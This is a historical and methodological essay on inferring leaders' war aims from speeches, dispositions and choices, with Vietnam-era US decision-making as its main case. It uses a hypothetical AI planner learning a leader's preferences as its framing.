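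Saunders looks for a president's beliefs in records from before his presidency, because it would be circular to infer them from his wars and then use them to explain the same wars. On her reading, John F. Kennedy was internally focused, and Dwight Eisenhower and Lyndon Johnson were externally focused. She argues that presidents then act on these beliefs long before any particular crisis, through appointments, budgets and new agencies. A president who has spent two years hiring development experts and training counterinsurgency forces will find it easier to choose a plan that needs them. So a leader's beliefs can shape which options he has as well as which one he chooses.

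This is the best evidence that something relevant to war aims exists before anyone presents a plan. But it rests mainly on three presidents, and the same scholar judged both their beliefs and their interventions. Knowing a leader's beliefs also leaves much uncertain about their aims. Eisenhower approved covert operations that overthrew the governments of Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. A leader who thought those countries' institutions made them dangerous might have wanted that, but so might one who cared only about which side they took in the Cold War.

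*Why Leaders Fight* (2015), by Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis, covers many more leaders in less detail. It uses data on the lives of heads of state and government since 1875, including their education, families, military service and time as rebels. In an earlier article based on more than 2,500 leaders, Horowitz and Stam found that former rebels and leaders who had served in the military without seeing combat were among the most likely to start military disputes and wars. One possible explanation is that military service makes people comfortable with using force, while combat also teaches them how much harm it does.

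Unlike most experiments on politicians, this research covers actual decisions in which lives were at stake. But the leaders' careers weren't assigned at random. A country that expects a war may choose a former officer to lead it, in which case the danger could explain both the choice of leader and the war. A leader's past is also fixed by the time she takes office, so it can't explain why her aims change during a war. Finally, these studies measure whether a leader used force, which doesn't show what she was fighting for. A former rebel who is quick to fight might be fighting for a border, a revolution or another term in office.

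### Scoring beliefs from speeches

Operational code analysis tries to measure a leader's beliefs repeatedly, so researchers can test whether those beliefs are stable. The name comes from Nathan Leites, who studied the Soviet leadership for the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s. In 1969 the political scientist Alexander George turned the idea into ten questions about a leader's beliefs, including whether politics is essentially harmony or conflict, how much control a leader has over events, and how best to pursue political goals. In 1998 Stephen Walker, Mark Schafer and Michael Young published a way to answer the questions by counting verbs, which software can now do.

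For each verb that describes a political action, the coder notes whether the speaker's own side or somebody else is acting. The coder then puts the verb into one of six categories. Supporting, promising and rewarding are cooperative, and opposing, threatening and punishing are hostile. Suppose Marn's president gives a speech with 20 such verbs. Eight of them describe Marn's actions, of which six are cooperative and two hostile. The other twelve describe what other countries and groups do, and of these three are cooperative and nine hostile. Three of the main scores would then be:

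- Her own approach to politics: (6 − 2) / 8 = +0.5, on a scale from −1 (entirely hostile) to +1 (entirely cooperative).
- Her view of the political world: (3 − 9) / 12 = −0.5, on the same scale.
- Her belief in her side's control over events: 8 / 20 = 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

On these scores, she sees the world as fairly hostile but prefers to cooperate, and she thinks others have somewhat more control over events than Marn has. Other scores are weighted by intensity, so punishing counts for more than threatening.

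Jonathan Renshon used this method in *Stability and Change in Belief Systems* (2008) to compare George W. Bush's beliefs at four points in time, starting before his presidency. Moving from candidate to president brought Bush new advisers and new information but made little difference to his scores. The attacks of September 11, 2001 made a significant difference, and afterwards his speeches portrayed a more hostile political world. Someone who learns from events could reasonably change in this way, and the change alone does not make his beliefs unstable in the sense that matters here, because the relevant facts had changed. But a profile of Bush from 2000 would have been a poor guide to the president who invaded Iraq. As a candidate, he had said that American troops should not be used for nation-building.

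It is hard to know how much Bush's own views changed. After Keld seizes the valley, any accurate speech by Marn's president will contain more verbs describing hostile acts by Keld, even if her general view of politics hasn't changed. Speechwriters also draft most such speeches, and presidents give them to persuade people. A score could therefore stay the same because the president kept the same speechwriters, or change because she was addressing a different audience.

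The method has a more basic limitation for anyone looking for war aims. "We will free the valley" and "we will free Keld" have the same subject and verb, so they add the same amount to these scores, even though the first describes a war that ends at the dam and the second describes one that ends in Keld's capital. A leader could move from one aim to the other without any change in her operational code.

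### What a lasting disposition leaves open

The experiments and the studies of dispositions have nearly opposite weaknesses. Experimenters can show that wording caused a difference in answers because they assign it at random, but nobody can rerun a cabinet meeting with different briefing papers. However, a politician who answers a survey has no advisers to consult, little time to think and nothing to lose by a careless answer, so wording may matter less in a real decision about war. Yet the advisers who might catch an inconsistency are often the same people who chose the wording, and they may all use the same description. A president would then see only one description of the choice, much like a participant who sees one version of the disease problem.

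The studies of dispositions cover real leaders over long periods, but the stable traits they find are general. A leader may have lasting beliefs about where threats come from, or a lasting readiness to use force, without having decided what she wants from a particular war. Suppose Marn's president spent twenty years in parliament arguing that dictatorships are dangerous neighbors. An AI planner that read her old speeches could reasonably raise its estimate of how much she would value a new government in Keld. That would be useful, because her choice of the dam plan does not settle how much she would value one.

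The old speeches would help much less in estimating how many more deaths she would accept to replace that government. If the experiments on politicians are a guide, her answer might depend on whether her staff talk about the soldiers who would die or the soldiers who would come home.

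## What did American leaders say they wanted in Vietnam?

Vietnam is one of the best wars for studying leaders' aims because so much of the private record is now public. An AI planner would rarely have this much to learn from. In 1967 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara ordered a secret history of American decisions about the war, which newspapers began publishing in 1971 as the Pentagon Papers. It reproduces many of the memos officials wrote to one another. President Lyndon Johnson also secretly recorded many of his telephone calls.

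When Johnson took office in November 1963, American advisers were helping South Vietnam's government fight the Viet Cong, Communist insurgents backed by North Vietnam. Four years later, about half a million American troops were there.

### The aim Johnson approved in 1964

On November 21, 1963, the day before President Kennedy's assassination, officials drafted a directive on Vietnam, which the historian KC Johnson has posted online. It described America's "central object" as helping the South Vietnamese win their own contest against the Communists. In March 1964, after visiting South Vietnam, McNamara described a much broader aim in a report to President Lyndon Johnson. *Reassessment of U.S. Objectives in South Vietnam* (1964) reproduces the key sentence: "We seek an independent non-Communist South Vietnam." The country did not have to join a Western alliance or host American bases, but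 it had to be free to accept outside help, including military help. McNamara argued that unless America achieved this aim, most of Southeast Asia would probably fall under Communist control or come to terms with it. He also said the rest of the world saw the conflict as a test of whether America could help a country defeat a Communist "war of liberation."

Johnson approved McNamara's report on March 17, and *National Security Action Memorandum No. 288* (McGeorge Bundy, 1964) informed the agencies that had to carry it out. But Johnson had not written the aim himself. Another official, William Bundy, had drafted a version of the report before McNamara's party left Washington, according to the State Department's *The McNamara-Taylor Mission To Vietnam and the McNamara Report, March 4–April 3*. The 1964 objective is therefore good evidence of what Johnson was willing to approve, but weaker evidence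 of how he would have answered an open question about his aims.

The measures he approved with it were small. They included newer aircraft for the South Vietnamese air force and a larger fertilizer program, and *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 1* puts their total cost at slightly more than $60 million at most. The Pentagon historians titled this section "Limited Measures for Limitless Aims." Someone who looked only at the budget would have inferred that Johnson wanted much less in Vietnam than his stated objective suggested.

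The objective the president approved in March 1964 affected later decisions. When officials drew up options for him late that year, they rejected withdrawal almost without considering it because, according to *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 2c*, it conflicted with that objective.

### Johnson's doubts in private

On May 27, 1964, ten weeks after approving the objective, Johnson telephoned Senator Richard Russell, an old friend who chaired the Armed Services Committee, and asked what he should do about Vietnam. Russell thought it was a terrible mess and of no real importance to the United States, except perhaps psychologically. Johnson replied that America was party to a treaty, and that if it ignored this one, other countries would assume it would ignore the rest. He also said that Congress would impeach a president who ran out on Vietnam. He talked about a sergeant on his staff who had six children,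 and said it chilled him to think of sending such a man to fight. The same day he told McGeorge Bundy that he didn't think Vietnam was worth fighting for, but didn't think America could get out either.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Johnson badly wanted an independent, non-Communist South Vietnam for its own sake. He seems to have cared about America's reputation for keeping promises, which is a possible war aim, and about what would happen to him if he broke one, which is a constraint. Historians disagree about which concern better explains his later decisions.

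The call is imperfect evidence of what Johnson thought. He knew that he was recording it, though Russell did not. Russell also opposed deeper involvement, and Johnson needed his support in the Senate, so Johnson had reason to sound reluctant. Still, he had much less reason to perform for Russell than for the public, and he told Bundy something similar.

### What the public heard in early 1965

In February 1965 Johnson decided to begin sustained bombing of North Vietnam. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 3* reproduces the short public statement he made a few days later, which officials quoted for weeks. He said America's purpose was to join in defending the freedom of "a brave people who are under attack." He also said America had no ambitions of its own and sought "no wider war."

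In a speech at Johns Hopkins University on April 7, Johnson offered unconditional discussions with the enemy and a billion-dollar American investment in developing Southeast Asia. Later that month he said the objective was "an independent South Vietnam, tied to no alliance," and free to choose its own relations with other countries. This was close to the aim he had approved in secret a year earlier, though without the word "non-Communist." He was also open about his concern for America's reputation, arguing at Johns Hopkins that abandoning South Vietnam would shake other countries' confidence in American promises.

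Johnson was much less open about means. On March 31 he told reporters that he knew of no far-reaching strategy that anyone was suggesting. The next day he made major decisions about whether American ground troops should go on the offensive, then ordered officials to avoid publicity and present the change as consistent with existing policy. So an AI that had read only his speeches could have learned his official aim fairly accurately but been badly wrong about what he was prepared to do to achieve it.

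### McNaughton's percentages

The most famous private statement of American aims came from John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense and one of McNamara's closest aides. On March 24, 1965, between Johnson's February statement and the Johns Hopkins speech, he wrote a first draft of a plan for the war. McNaughton's *Proposed Course of Action re Vietnam* (1965) includes an annex that opens with a list of American aims, in which "SVN" stands for South Vietnam:

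- **70 percent:** "To avoid a humiliating US defeat (to our reputation as a guarantor)." A guarantor here is a country that promises to protect others.
- **20 percent:** "To keep SVN (and then adjacent) territory from Chinese hands." Many American officials saw North Vietnam as an instrument of Chinese expansion.
- **10 percent:** "To permit the people of SVN to enjoy a better, freer way of life."
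- **Listed without a percentage:** "To emerge from crisis without unacceptable taint from methods used."
- **Not an aim:** to "help a friend," although McNaughton added that it would be hard for America to stay if the South Vietnamese asked it to leave.

The wording matches the copy in the Pentagon Papers volume on the bombing. *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 a*, a later volume, quotes only the three aims with percentages and omits the last two lines. Five weeks before the draft, Johnson had told the public that America's purpose was to help defend a brave people. In the final line, McNaughton ruled out a very similar purpose for the war. Yet one purpose of bombing listed in the same draft was to show the world how far America would go "for a friend." McNaughton wanted America to be seen helping a friend for the sake of its reputation.

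The draft also calls progress inside South Vietnam "our main aim." This need not contradict the percentages, since progress there would help prevent a humiliating defeat. But a program that searched government documents for the words "main aim" would have found this nearer goal and missed the ultimate one.

### What the percentages would tell a planner

McNaughton's list looks like what an AI planner needs. The planner could rate each likely outcome from 0 to 1 on each of the three weighted aims, multiply by the weights and add up the results:

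score = 0.7 × reputation + 0.2 × territory + 0.1 × way of life

Suppose a planner is comparing two plans. The first is to fight hard for two years and lose anyway. The planner might rate this 0.7 for reputation, because America would have visibly tried, and 0 for the other two aims, for a weighted total of 0.49. The second is to leave now and accept a coalition government that includes Communists. This might rate 0.2 for reputation and 0.5 for each of the other aims, for a weighted total of 0.14 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.29. The ratings are invented, but the preference for fighting and losing over a quick compromise fits McNaughton's draft. He wrote that, however badly the region fared over the next one to three years, America had to emerge as a "good doctor" who had kept promises, taken risks and "gotten bloodied."

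This result depends on what counts as zero. The planner might set zero for reputation at the collapse of every American alliance, which is much worse than anything likely to follow from Vietnam. If the old zero becomes 0.7 on this longer scale, the two plans rate 0.91 and 0.76 for reputation, and their totals become 0.64 and 0.68. Leaving now becomes the better plan, although the weights and the facts are the same. A 70 percent weight on reputation doesn't give a trade-off rate until someone specifies how much reputation is being traded for how much territory.

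The list also doesn't include a weight for American deaths. On the original scale, fighting on scores 0.20 higher than leaving. If every 10,000 American deaths subtract 0.05, fighting on remains better until it causes 40,000 more American deaths than leaving. If they subtract 0.20, which is also compatible with the percentages, it stops being better at 10,000. McNamara warned Johnson in November 1965 that, with the reinforcements he was recommending, American deaths could reach 1,000 a month. At that rate, the United States would reach the lower limit in ten months and the higher one in a little over three years.

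McNaughton's percentages also don't specify when a humiliation would count. George Ball, the under secretary of state, proposed in mid-1965 that America cut its losses. The Pentagon historians describe him as willing to accept a certain but limited humiliation soon to avoid a likely military defeat later, when America would be more deeply involved. Ball could have agreed with McNaughton that avoiding humiliation was 70 percent of the aim and still wanted to leave, if he was thinking about America's reputation ten years later and his colleagues about the next twelve months.

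Finally, these weights came from an assistant secretary. The Pentagon historians quote his draft at length but do not report that Johnson read it. They also find that the word "humiliation," or something equivalent, appears in "countless memoranda" from that spring and summer, so McNaughton was probably right about what most worried the people around him. But his list omits Congress, the next election and Johnson's domestic program. Johnson's own list might well have included them, judging by the call to Russell.

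### The troop debate of 1965

In April 1965 McNamara and the senior commanders agreed on a total of 17 battalions of American and allied ground troops for Vietnam. By July the number was 44. *Phase I in the Build-Up of U.S. Forces*, another volume of the Pentagon Papers, concludes that the argument between those dates was fundamentally "a debate over objectives." The smaller force would hold areas along the coast and show the enemy that it could not win, while the larger force would go out and defeat the enemy. The larger force made sense only once officials had agreed that America would neither leave nor settle for a stalemate.

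This seems to conflict with the volume on 1964 and early 1965, which finds no serious debate about changing American objectives. Both can be right, because nearly everyone still endorsed an independent, non-Communist South Vietnam as their preferred result. They disagreed about how much less they could accept, and that minimum determined how many troops to send.

Their memoranda from late June and July show how much they disagreed. Secretary of State Dean Rusk wrote that the central objective was to keep North Vietnam from taking over the South by force. He thought America had to achieve this without a general war "if possible," which implied that it might have to risk one. Ball thought the South was a lost cause. McNamara listed nine elements of a favorable outcome, including an end to Viet Cong attacks and a South Vietnamese government that was independent and "hopefully pro-US, but possibly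 genuinely neutral." He wrote that America could decide whether to settle for less when real bargaining began.

That postponement is a problem for any attempt to learn McNamara's aims. An AI could have learned all nine of his elements, but not which he would give up first, because he apparently had not decided. It would have been reasonable for him to wait for more information, but it would then have been a mistake to treat whatever he eventually accepted as something he had wanted all along.

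The record is thinnest on Johnson, the person who mattered most. The historians of the troop debate worked from the secretary of defense's files, and they acknowledge that it is "not clear" what Johnson and McNamara expected from the 44 battalions.

### "The present US objective"

In January 1966, with large numbers of American troops now in combat, McNaughton wrote in another paper on the war, "The present US objective in Vietnam is to avoid humiliation." He thought the reasons for going in had been varied but were by now "largely academic." In his view, America had stayed only to preserve its reputation as a guarantor, not to save a friend or to deny the Communists more land and people.

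Ten months earlier, McNaughton had given 20 percent of the weight to keeping territory out of Chinese hands and 10 percent to the South Vietnamese way of life. Now he gave them almost none. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been describing how the policy had changed as America committed more troops and had more to lose by failing. He also applied the new account to the past, writing that America had gambled "at each decision point" to avoid the damage of breaking its commitment. An AI that asked him in 1966 what the war's purpose had been in 1965 would have got a different answer from the one he wrote in 1965.

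The new account allowed a much less ambitious settlement. If only reputation mattered, McNaughton argued, America could say it had met its commitment as long as North Vietnam did not take the South by force. America could then accept a coalition government that included Communists, a neutral or even anti-American government, or a free decision by the South to join the North. The aim Johnson had approved in 1964 ruled out at least some of these outcomes.

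Yet for the coming months McNaughton, much like the military commands, recommended more battalions and heavier bombing. He feared that if America visibly reduced its aims, the South Vietnamese government would collapse and North Vietnam would sense weakness. He therefore proposed to keep fighting as if for victory while privately being ready to compromise. So someone who wanted the full 1964 objective and someone who wanted only to avoid embarrassment could have made the same choices in early 1966. The second person would also have had good reason to hide their aim, even from most of the government.

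It is unclear how far McNaughton's view spread. Some of his doubts about the bombing reappeared within days in a memorandum from McNamara to the president, but the Pentagon historians do not trace the passage on humiliation beyond his paper.

### 1967 and 1968

In May 1967 McNaughton drafted a memorandum for McNamara proposing to make a narrower aim official. The United States would be committed only to seeing that the South Vietnamese could determine their own future, and that commitment would end if they stopped helping themselves. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that the proposal departed from established policy, and Johnson did not adopt it.

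In public, Johnson continued to connect the war to American security, but with less certainty about the consequences of losing. In San Antonio in September 1967, he admitted that he could not say for sure that a Communist conquest of South Vietnam would lead to the conquest of Southeast Asia, though he was unwilling to take the risk. On March 31, 1968, he announced that he was halting most of the bombing and would not run again. In the same speech, he said that America's objective had been to make North Vietnam recognize that it could not take over the South by force, and had never been to annihilate the enemy.

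That is almost the aim Rusk wrote down in July 1965, so this part of the policy was arguably stable for more than two and a half years. It is also close to what McNaughton considered, in 1966, the minimum America could accept. A leader who stated this aim could therefore have held it all along or have settled for it after wanting more.

### Counting reasons and asking generals

In *Official Justifications for America's Role in Indochina, 1949–67* (1975), Hugh Arnold counted 22 reasons that American officials gave for the country's involvement. Critics of the war's management, notably the Army colonel Harry Summers, contrasted these 22 reasons with North Vietnam's single objective of conquering the South.

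The comparison is a bit unfair. Arnold counted reasons, and a leader can have many reasons for wanting one result. For example, a leader could want an independent South Vietnam both to protect Thailand and to keep a promise. The total also depends on how finely one divides the reasons, and it covers 18 years and four presidents. A planner should still worry about the number, because different reasons can justify ending the war at different points. If the war is meant to protect Thailand, America might give up South Vietnam and defend the Thai border, but doing so would break a promise to South Vietnam.

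For *The War Managers* (1977), Douglas Kinnard, a retired general who became a political scientist, sent a questionnaire to 173 Army generals who had held command in Vietnam and had to turn the war's aims into operations. About two-thirds replied, and nearly 70 percent of them thought the war's objectives had been less than clear.

The generals answered after American troops had left, when it was tempting to blame civilians for the outcome, and those who replied may have been more critical than those who didn't. Their answers also can't show whether Johnson knew what he wanted, since a president can have a definite aim and explain it badly, or conceal it for the reasons McNaughton gave. But an AI planner in the field would have taken its instructions from these generals, and most of them were unsure what the war was supposed to achieve.

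## Do the choices made in Vietnam show what presidents wanted or what limited them?

Historians have spent more than fifty years trying to infer American presidents' aims from their decisions in Vietnam, which is roughly what an AI would do using inverse reinforcement learning. Historians also have thousands of pages of private documents and many hours of tape. They agree on most of what the presidents decided but still disagree about whether those decisions reveal what the presidents wanted or what they feared.

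### What Kennedy expected in 1961

An observer can't infer a leader's aim from a choice without knowing what the leader expected the choice to achieve. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., a former Kennedy aide, argued in the 1960s that presidents had stumbled into a quagmire, each taking a small step because he reasonably thought it would be the last one necessary. On that account, they were trying to save South Vietnam and took only small steps because they underestimated what saving it would require.

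Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon official who leaked the Pentagon Papers, attacked this account in an article in the Congressional Research Service's *The "Pentagon Papers" and Related U.S. Press Reports* (1971). His main example comes from the fall of 1961, when Kennedy sent General Maxwell Taylor and Walt Rostow, a White House aide, to Saigon. They recommended sending 8,000 to 10,000 American combat troops, and Taylor reported that the program to save South Vietnam would not succeed without them. Kennedy approved most of the program, including more military advisers, but not the combat troops. He told Schlesinger that sending troops would be like taking a drink, because the effect would wear off and he would need another.

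So Kennedy chose the small step even though his advisers had told him it would at best put off defeat. Newspaper readers believed he had been promised it would work, because officials had told reporters that Taylor opposed sending combat troops. An AI that learned from the newspapers would have known what Kennedy chose but been wrong about what he expected to happen. It would probably have concluded that he was trying to win with a small commitment.

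### Ellsberg's stalemate machine

Ellsberg wanted to explain why four presidents in a row chose policies that their own advisers considered inadequate. He proposed a set of rules that he called the stalemate machine. In the version he published in *Papers on the War* (Ellsberg, 1972), they are roughly as follows:

1. Do not lose South Vietnam to the Communists, or appear likely to, before the next election.
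2. Unless Rule 1 makes it essential, do not take any of ten drastic steps. These include bombing North Vietnam, sending combat troops, mobilizing the reserves, invading the North and using nuclear weapons.
3. Keep the risk of defeat in the next six months very low, breaking Rule 2 only as far as necessary. Within those limits, try to win.

In early 1965 South Vietnam's government seemed close to collapse, which risked breaking Rule 1. Advisers and money had not been enough, so a president following these rules would bomb the North, then send combat troops if bombing did not help. He would not mobilize the reserves or invade the North, because he could avoid defeat for the time being without either. Johnson did much the same. He began sustained bombing in February, sent combat troops from March, and in July approved a far larger force without calling up the reserves.

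Ellsberg acknowledged that he wrote the rules to match decisions he already knew about, so their fit is less impressive than it looks. He claimed only that presidents had acted "as if" they followed the rules, and he admitted that he could not prove any of them had seen the problem that way. He added that similar models with different emphases could fit the evidence equally well.

Ellsberg's best case is the earliest one. In May 1950 President Harry Truman's administration approved a first $10 million to help France fight the Communist-led Viet Minh. America had no troops in Indochina, had not promised to defend it and had little prestige at stake there, so several common explanations of later decisions cannot apply to this one. Officials saw little hope that France would win. But Republicans were accusing the administration of losing China to Communism, and Senator Joseph McCarthy had just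 begun to claim that Communists had infiltrated the State Department. Ellsberg concludes that Truman's officials paid to postpone another loss to Communism until they were out of office.

The presidents may also have thought that a Communist Indochina would be dangerous in itself. Ellsberg accepts that they believed, to varying degrees, what they said in public about the Cold War, and that domestic politics therefore pushed them in the same direction as their own ideas about what was good for America. When a leader's aim and his constraints favor the same choice, we can't tell from the choice which of them mattered.

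### Gelb and Betts on avoiding defeat

Leslie Gelb, who directed the team that wrote the Pentagon Papers, agreed with much of Ellsberg's description. In the New York Review of Books in December 1971, he argued that presidents usually took the minimum steps they thought necessary, at first to prevent defeat and later to improve the situation. He and the political scientist Richard Betts developed the argument in *The Irony of Vietnam* (Gelb and Betts, 1979). They concluded that American policy in Vietnam failed but the decision-making system worked, because it sustained a commitment that six administrations believed in.

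Gelb and Ellsberg had both worked on the Pentagon Papers, so they had seen many of the same secret documents. They largely agreed on the pattern of decisions but disagreed about the motive. Gelb read Ellsberg as saying that presidents fought mainly to keep the White House. Gelb himself thought they fought mainly to preserve American prestige and to avoid a larger war elsewhere, though he accepted that they also feared the political turmoil at home that might follow a Communist victory.

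Gelb also inferred that the presidents had never sought a military victory. The generals promised success only if they could use more force than the presidents would allow. The Joint Chiefs wanted to bomb every target in North Vietnam from the start, in an eight-week campaign, and General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam, wanted to send troops into Laos and Cambodia. Johnson refused both. Gelb conceded that Johnson might have wanted to win outright, "but his actions were not consistent with this end."

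This inference is too strong. A president who badly wanted victory might have refused the same requests because he feared a war with China. Gelb himself mentions that officials objected to the generals' proposals partly because of the risk with the Russians and Chinese. Johnson's refusals show only that he did not want victory enough to take that risk.

### One decision, two possible presidents

A small calculation shows why "do not lose" is so hard to classify. Imagine two presidents facing Johnson's decision of July 1965. One values a non-Communist South Vietnam at 10 points and doesn't worry about the reaction at home. The other doesn't care what happens to South Vietnam but expects Congress and the voters to punish him by 10 points if it falls. Both subtract 4 points for the lives and money they expect to lose by sending troops, and 15 for invading North Vietnam, mostly because China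 might enter the war. Both expect either course to save South Vietnam for the time being.

| | Leave | Send troops | Invade the North |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a non-Communist South Vietnam | 0 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 − 15 = −5 |
| Fears the reaction at home | −10 | −4 | −15 |

Both presidents send troops. The second president scores each plan exactly 10 points lower than the first does, so they would rank any set of these plans in the same order. An AI couldn't tell them apart even by watching them make this decision a hundred times. Yet avoiding defeat is a war aim for the first president and a constraint on the second. The difference matters a great deal when an AI plans for one of them, because the second would be delighted with a plan that gave up South Vietnam quietly and the first would be appalled.

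The two presidents would make different choices from each other if the reaction at home mattered less. If it subtracted only 2 points, the president who feared it would withdraw, for a score of −2, and the other would still send troops. The choices of a president who will never face the voters again provide a fairly close version of this test.

Johnson no longer faced re-election once he withdrew from the 1968 race. He soon began talks, but he kept about half a million troops in Vietnam for the rest of his term. This is evidence against the idea that he was fighting only to be re-elected, but weaker evidence against a broader domestic motive. Ellsberg's idea of domestic politics included the future of a president's party, his place in history and his self-respect, all of which a retiring president may still care about. According to a New York Times article reprinted by the Congressional Research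 Service, the Pentagon historians could not tell whether Johnson limited the bombing that spring because he had lowered his aims or because he wanted to buy time with the American public.

### Logevall's case that Johnson could have left

In *Lyndon Johnson and Vietnam* (2004), the historian Fredrik Logevall argues that neither domestic nor foreign pressure forced Johnson into the war. He thinks the reaction at home to a withdrawal in early 1965 would have been mild, and that Johnson could have withstood the political damage. Logevall had already made the case at length in *Choosing War*, where he argued that the war was unnecessary even by the standards of the time.

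Johnson had just won a landslide against Barry Goldwater, who had campaigned as a hawk. His party had large majorities in both houses of Congress, and its most respected voices on foreign policy, including Senator Russell, opposed a bigger war. Logevall judges that a clear majority of the Senate's Democrats and moderate Republicans opposed escalation or were ambivalent about it. Large majorities of the public supported negotiations, but also supported keeping the American commitment at its existing level. Most allies sympathized with the aim of an independent South Vietnam but declined to send troops, and many of their officials doubted that the outcome mattered much to Western security.

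In a February 1965 memorandum, Hubert Humphrey, the new vice president, told Johnson that 1965 was "the year of minimum political risk" for cutting America's losses. He predicted that if the war grew, the opposition would come from liberals, independents and labor. Humphrey knew Democratic politics at least as well as Johnson did, and he had helped drive Communists out of the labor movement.

The military forecasts supported Humphrey. In July the commandant of the Marine Corps told Johnson that victory would take five years and 500,000 troops. On that estimate, the war would still be going on at the 1968 election. The Democrats had lost the White House in 1952 during a long, indecisive war in Korea. A president who cared only about winning elections therefore had a good reason to leave Vietnam in 1965. Ellsberg's rules can only explain why Johnson stayed if presidents give far more weight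 to the next few months than to the next few years, as Rule 3 assumes.

Logevall argues that Johnson fought on mainly because he feared the personal humiliation of a defeat, not because of elections. In his account, Johnson also worried about American credibility and his domestic program, and regarded even a negotiated withdrawal as a defeat. In late 1963 Johnson had already said that he would not be the president who lost Vietnam. In meetings he described withdrawal as "cutting and running," which made fighting on look like the only option.

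Logevall makes a good case that the political constraint was weaker than Johnson said, but it is harder to show that Johnson knew this. A leader is limited by the punishment he expects, and Johnson had told Russell that Congress would impeach a president who ran out on Vietnam. Logevall acknowledges that the senators who might have reassured Johnson mostly kept quiet in public, so he couldn't be sure that they would defend him. Logevall also accepts that Johnson had much less freedom to choose by July, after he had sent bombers and troops and staked his credibility on the result, so by then the constraint was partly real and Johnson had partly created it.

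In The Wilson Quarterly's *Misadventure Revisited*, Betts calls Johnson "a most reluctant warrior" and says that he kept looking for alternatives after the 1964 election. One of Johnson's remarks from early 1965 fits both this view and Logevall's. *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions*, a chapter on McNamara's part in the war, quotes him as saying, "I don't think anything will be as bad as losing," and in the same sentence he said he saw no way of winning. The remark is good evidence that Johnson thought defeat was the worst outcome, but it is unclear whether he meant worst for the South Vietnamese, for America's reputation or for himself.

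### Nixon, Kissinger and the "decent interval"

Richard Nixon inherited the war in January 1969, and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, negotiated with North Vietnam. The agreement of January 27, 1973 required American troops to leave but let North Vietnamese troops already in the South stay. Saigon fell 27 months later, on April 30, 1975.

The historians Jeffrey Kimball and Ken Hughes argue that Nixon and Kissinger eventually sought only a "decent interval." The Miller Center's *Nixon, Kissinger, and the 'Decent Interval'* defines this as a face-saving delay of a year or two between the last American withdrawal and the Communist takeover. Kissinger always maintained that he and Nixon had meant the settlement to last, and that it failed because Congress and the Watergate scandal kept America from enforcing it.

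The two accounts predict different behavior. If an interval was enough, Nixon and Kissinger should have traded away terms that Saigon needed for its long-term survival, worried mainly about when it would collapse and who would get the blame, and done little to save it once the interval was over. If they wanted a lasting settlement, they should have kept arming Saigon and bombed the North when it broke the agreement. Letting North Vietnamese troops stay in the South fits the first account. Nixon also wrote secret letters to South Vietnam's president, Nguyen Van Thieu, promising to retaliate for violations, which fits the second. But Nixon needed Thieu to accept the agreement, so he might have made these promises even if he didn't intend to keep them.

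The most important evidence is a White House tape, *Richard Nixon and Henry A. Kissinger on 3 August 1972*, in the Presidential Recordings Digital Edition. Nixon says winning the election is "terribly important," then asks whether America could still have a viable foreign policy if North Vietnam "gobbles up" the South in a year or two. Kissinger answers that it could if the collapse looked like the result of South Vietnamese incompetence, but that it would be different if America had visibly pushed Thieu over the brink within three or four months. He says they therefore need a formula to hold things together for "a year or two," after which Vietnam will be "a backwater." If they settle in October, he says, nobody will care by January 1974.

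In the taped conversation *Richard Nixon and Henry A. Kissinger on 2 August 1972* (Presidential Recordings Digital Edition, 2014), Kissinger discusses breaking off the talks in early October and resuming them on November 9, two days after the election. This shows that he was thinking about the election's timing, but not which kind of settlement he wanted, since a president could time a lasting peace for political advantage as easily as a temporary one.

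Hughes, who transcribed the August 3 tape, calls it a "taped confession," according to CBS News. The tape comes close to a confession by Kissinger, but Nixon's view is less clear. Within a few sentences, Nixon says that the South Vietnamese will probably do fairly well because the North is so badly hurt, and that South Vietnam can probably never survive anyway. Larry Berman, another scholar of Nixon, thinks Nixon had more doubts about the decent interval than Kissinger did. Kissinger insisted that Nixon never seriously considered abandoning Saigon, and cited letters in which Nixon told him the opposite of what Nixon says on the tape. Kissinger was defending his own reputation, but the letters are also evidence.

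In much of the August 3 conversation, Nixon and Kissinger discuss what they could tolerate, which may not be what they wanted. People often plan for a result they would rather avoid. The historian Johannes Kadura takes roughly this view in *The War after the War* (2016), arguing that Nixon and Kissinger tried to preserve South Vietnam while also preparing to protect American credibility if it fell. On this reading, they preferred a lasting settlement, and a decent interval was the least they would accept.

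Nixon's behavior after the agreement doesn't show whether he had intended to enforce it. Congress banned American combat operations in Indochina from August 15, 1973, and Nixon resigned a year later. For about six months before the ban, he could have bombed North Vietnam again in response to its violations, but he didn't. Watergate was already weakening him by the spring, so he may have held back because he no longer dared to enforce the agreement, or because he had never intended to.

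Nixon's re-election in November 1972 is another partial test, because he no longer had to face the voters. He bombed Hanoi heavily in December but then accepted terms close to those Kissinger had negotiated in October, so the election was probably not the main thing that had kept him from holding out for better ones. But by then Congress was threatening to cut off money for the war, so he faced a new constraint in place of the election.

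### The decision Kennedy never had to make

In October 1963 the White House announced that it expected to bring 1,000 American advisers home by the end of the year and most of the rest by the end of 1965. Kennedy died the following month. *If Kennedy had lived*, by the historian Marc Selverstone, recounts that planning for the withdrawal had begun in mid-1962 and that officials canceled it under Johnson in the spring of 1964. Whether Kennedy would have gone through with it is one of the most debated questions about the war.

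Kennedy's aide Kenneth O'Donnell told a story that, if true, would be unusually direct evidence that politics constrained Kennedy, because in it Kennedy describes both what he wanted and what stopped him. O'Donnell said that in the spring of 1963 Kennedy told Senator Mike Mansfield, who had been urging him to pull out, that he now agreed on a complete withdrawal. But Kennedy said he could not do it until 1965, after his re-election, because withdrawing earlier would provoke a conservative outcry that might cost him the presidency. Mansfield supported O'Donnell's account.

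The story warrants caution, partly because O'Donnell published it after the war had become a disaster. McCarthy (2024) observes in *Tom McCarthy on Marc J. Selverstone's The Kennedy Withdrawal* that Kennedy's advisers were keen to assert that he would not have escalated. Kennedy may also have told the senator what he wanted to hear. Betts argued in The Wilson Quarterly that Kennedy's actions contradict the story, because he kept adding aid and advisers, endorsed the coup against South Vietnam's president in 1963, and reaffirmed the American commitment more than he needed to if he planned to leave.

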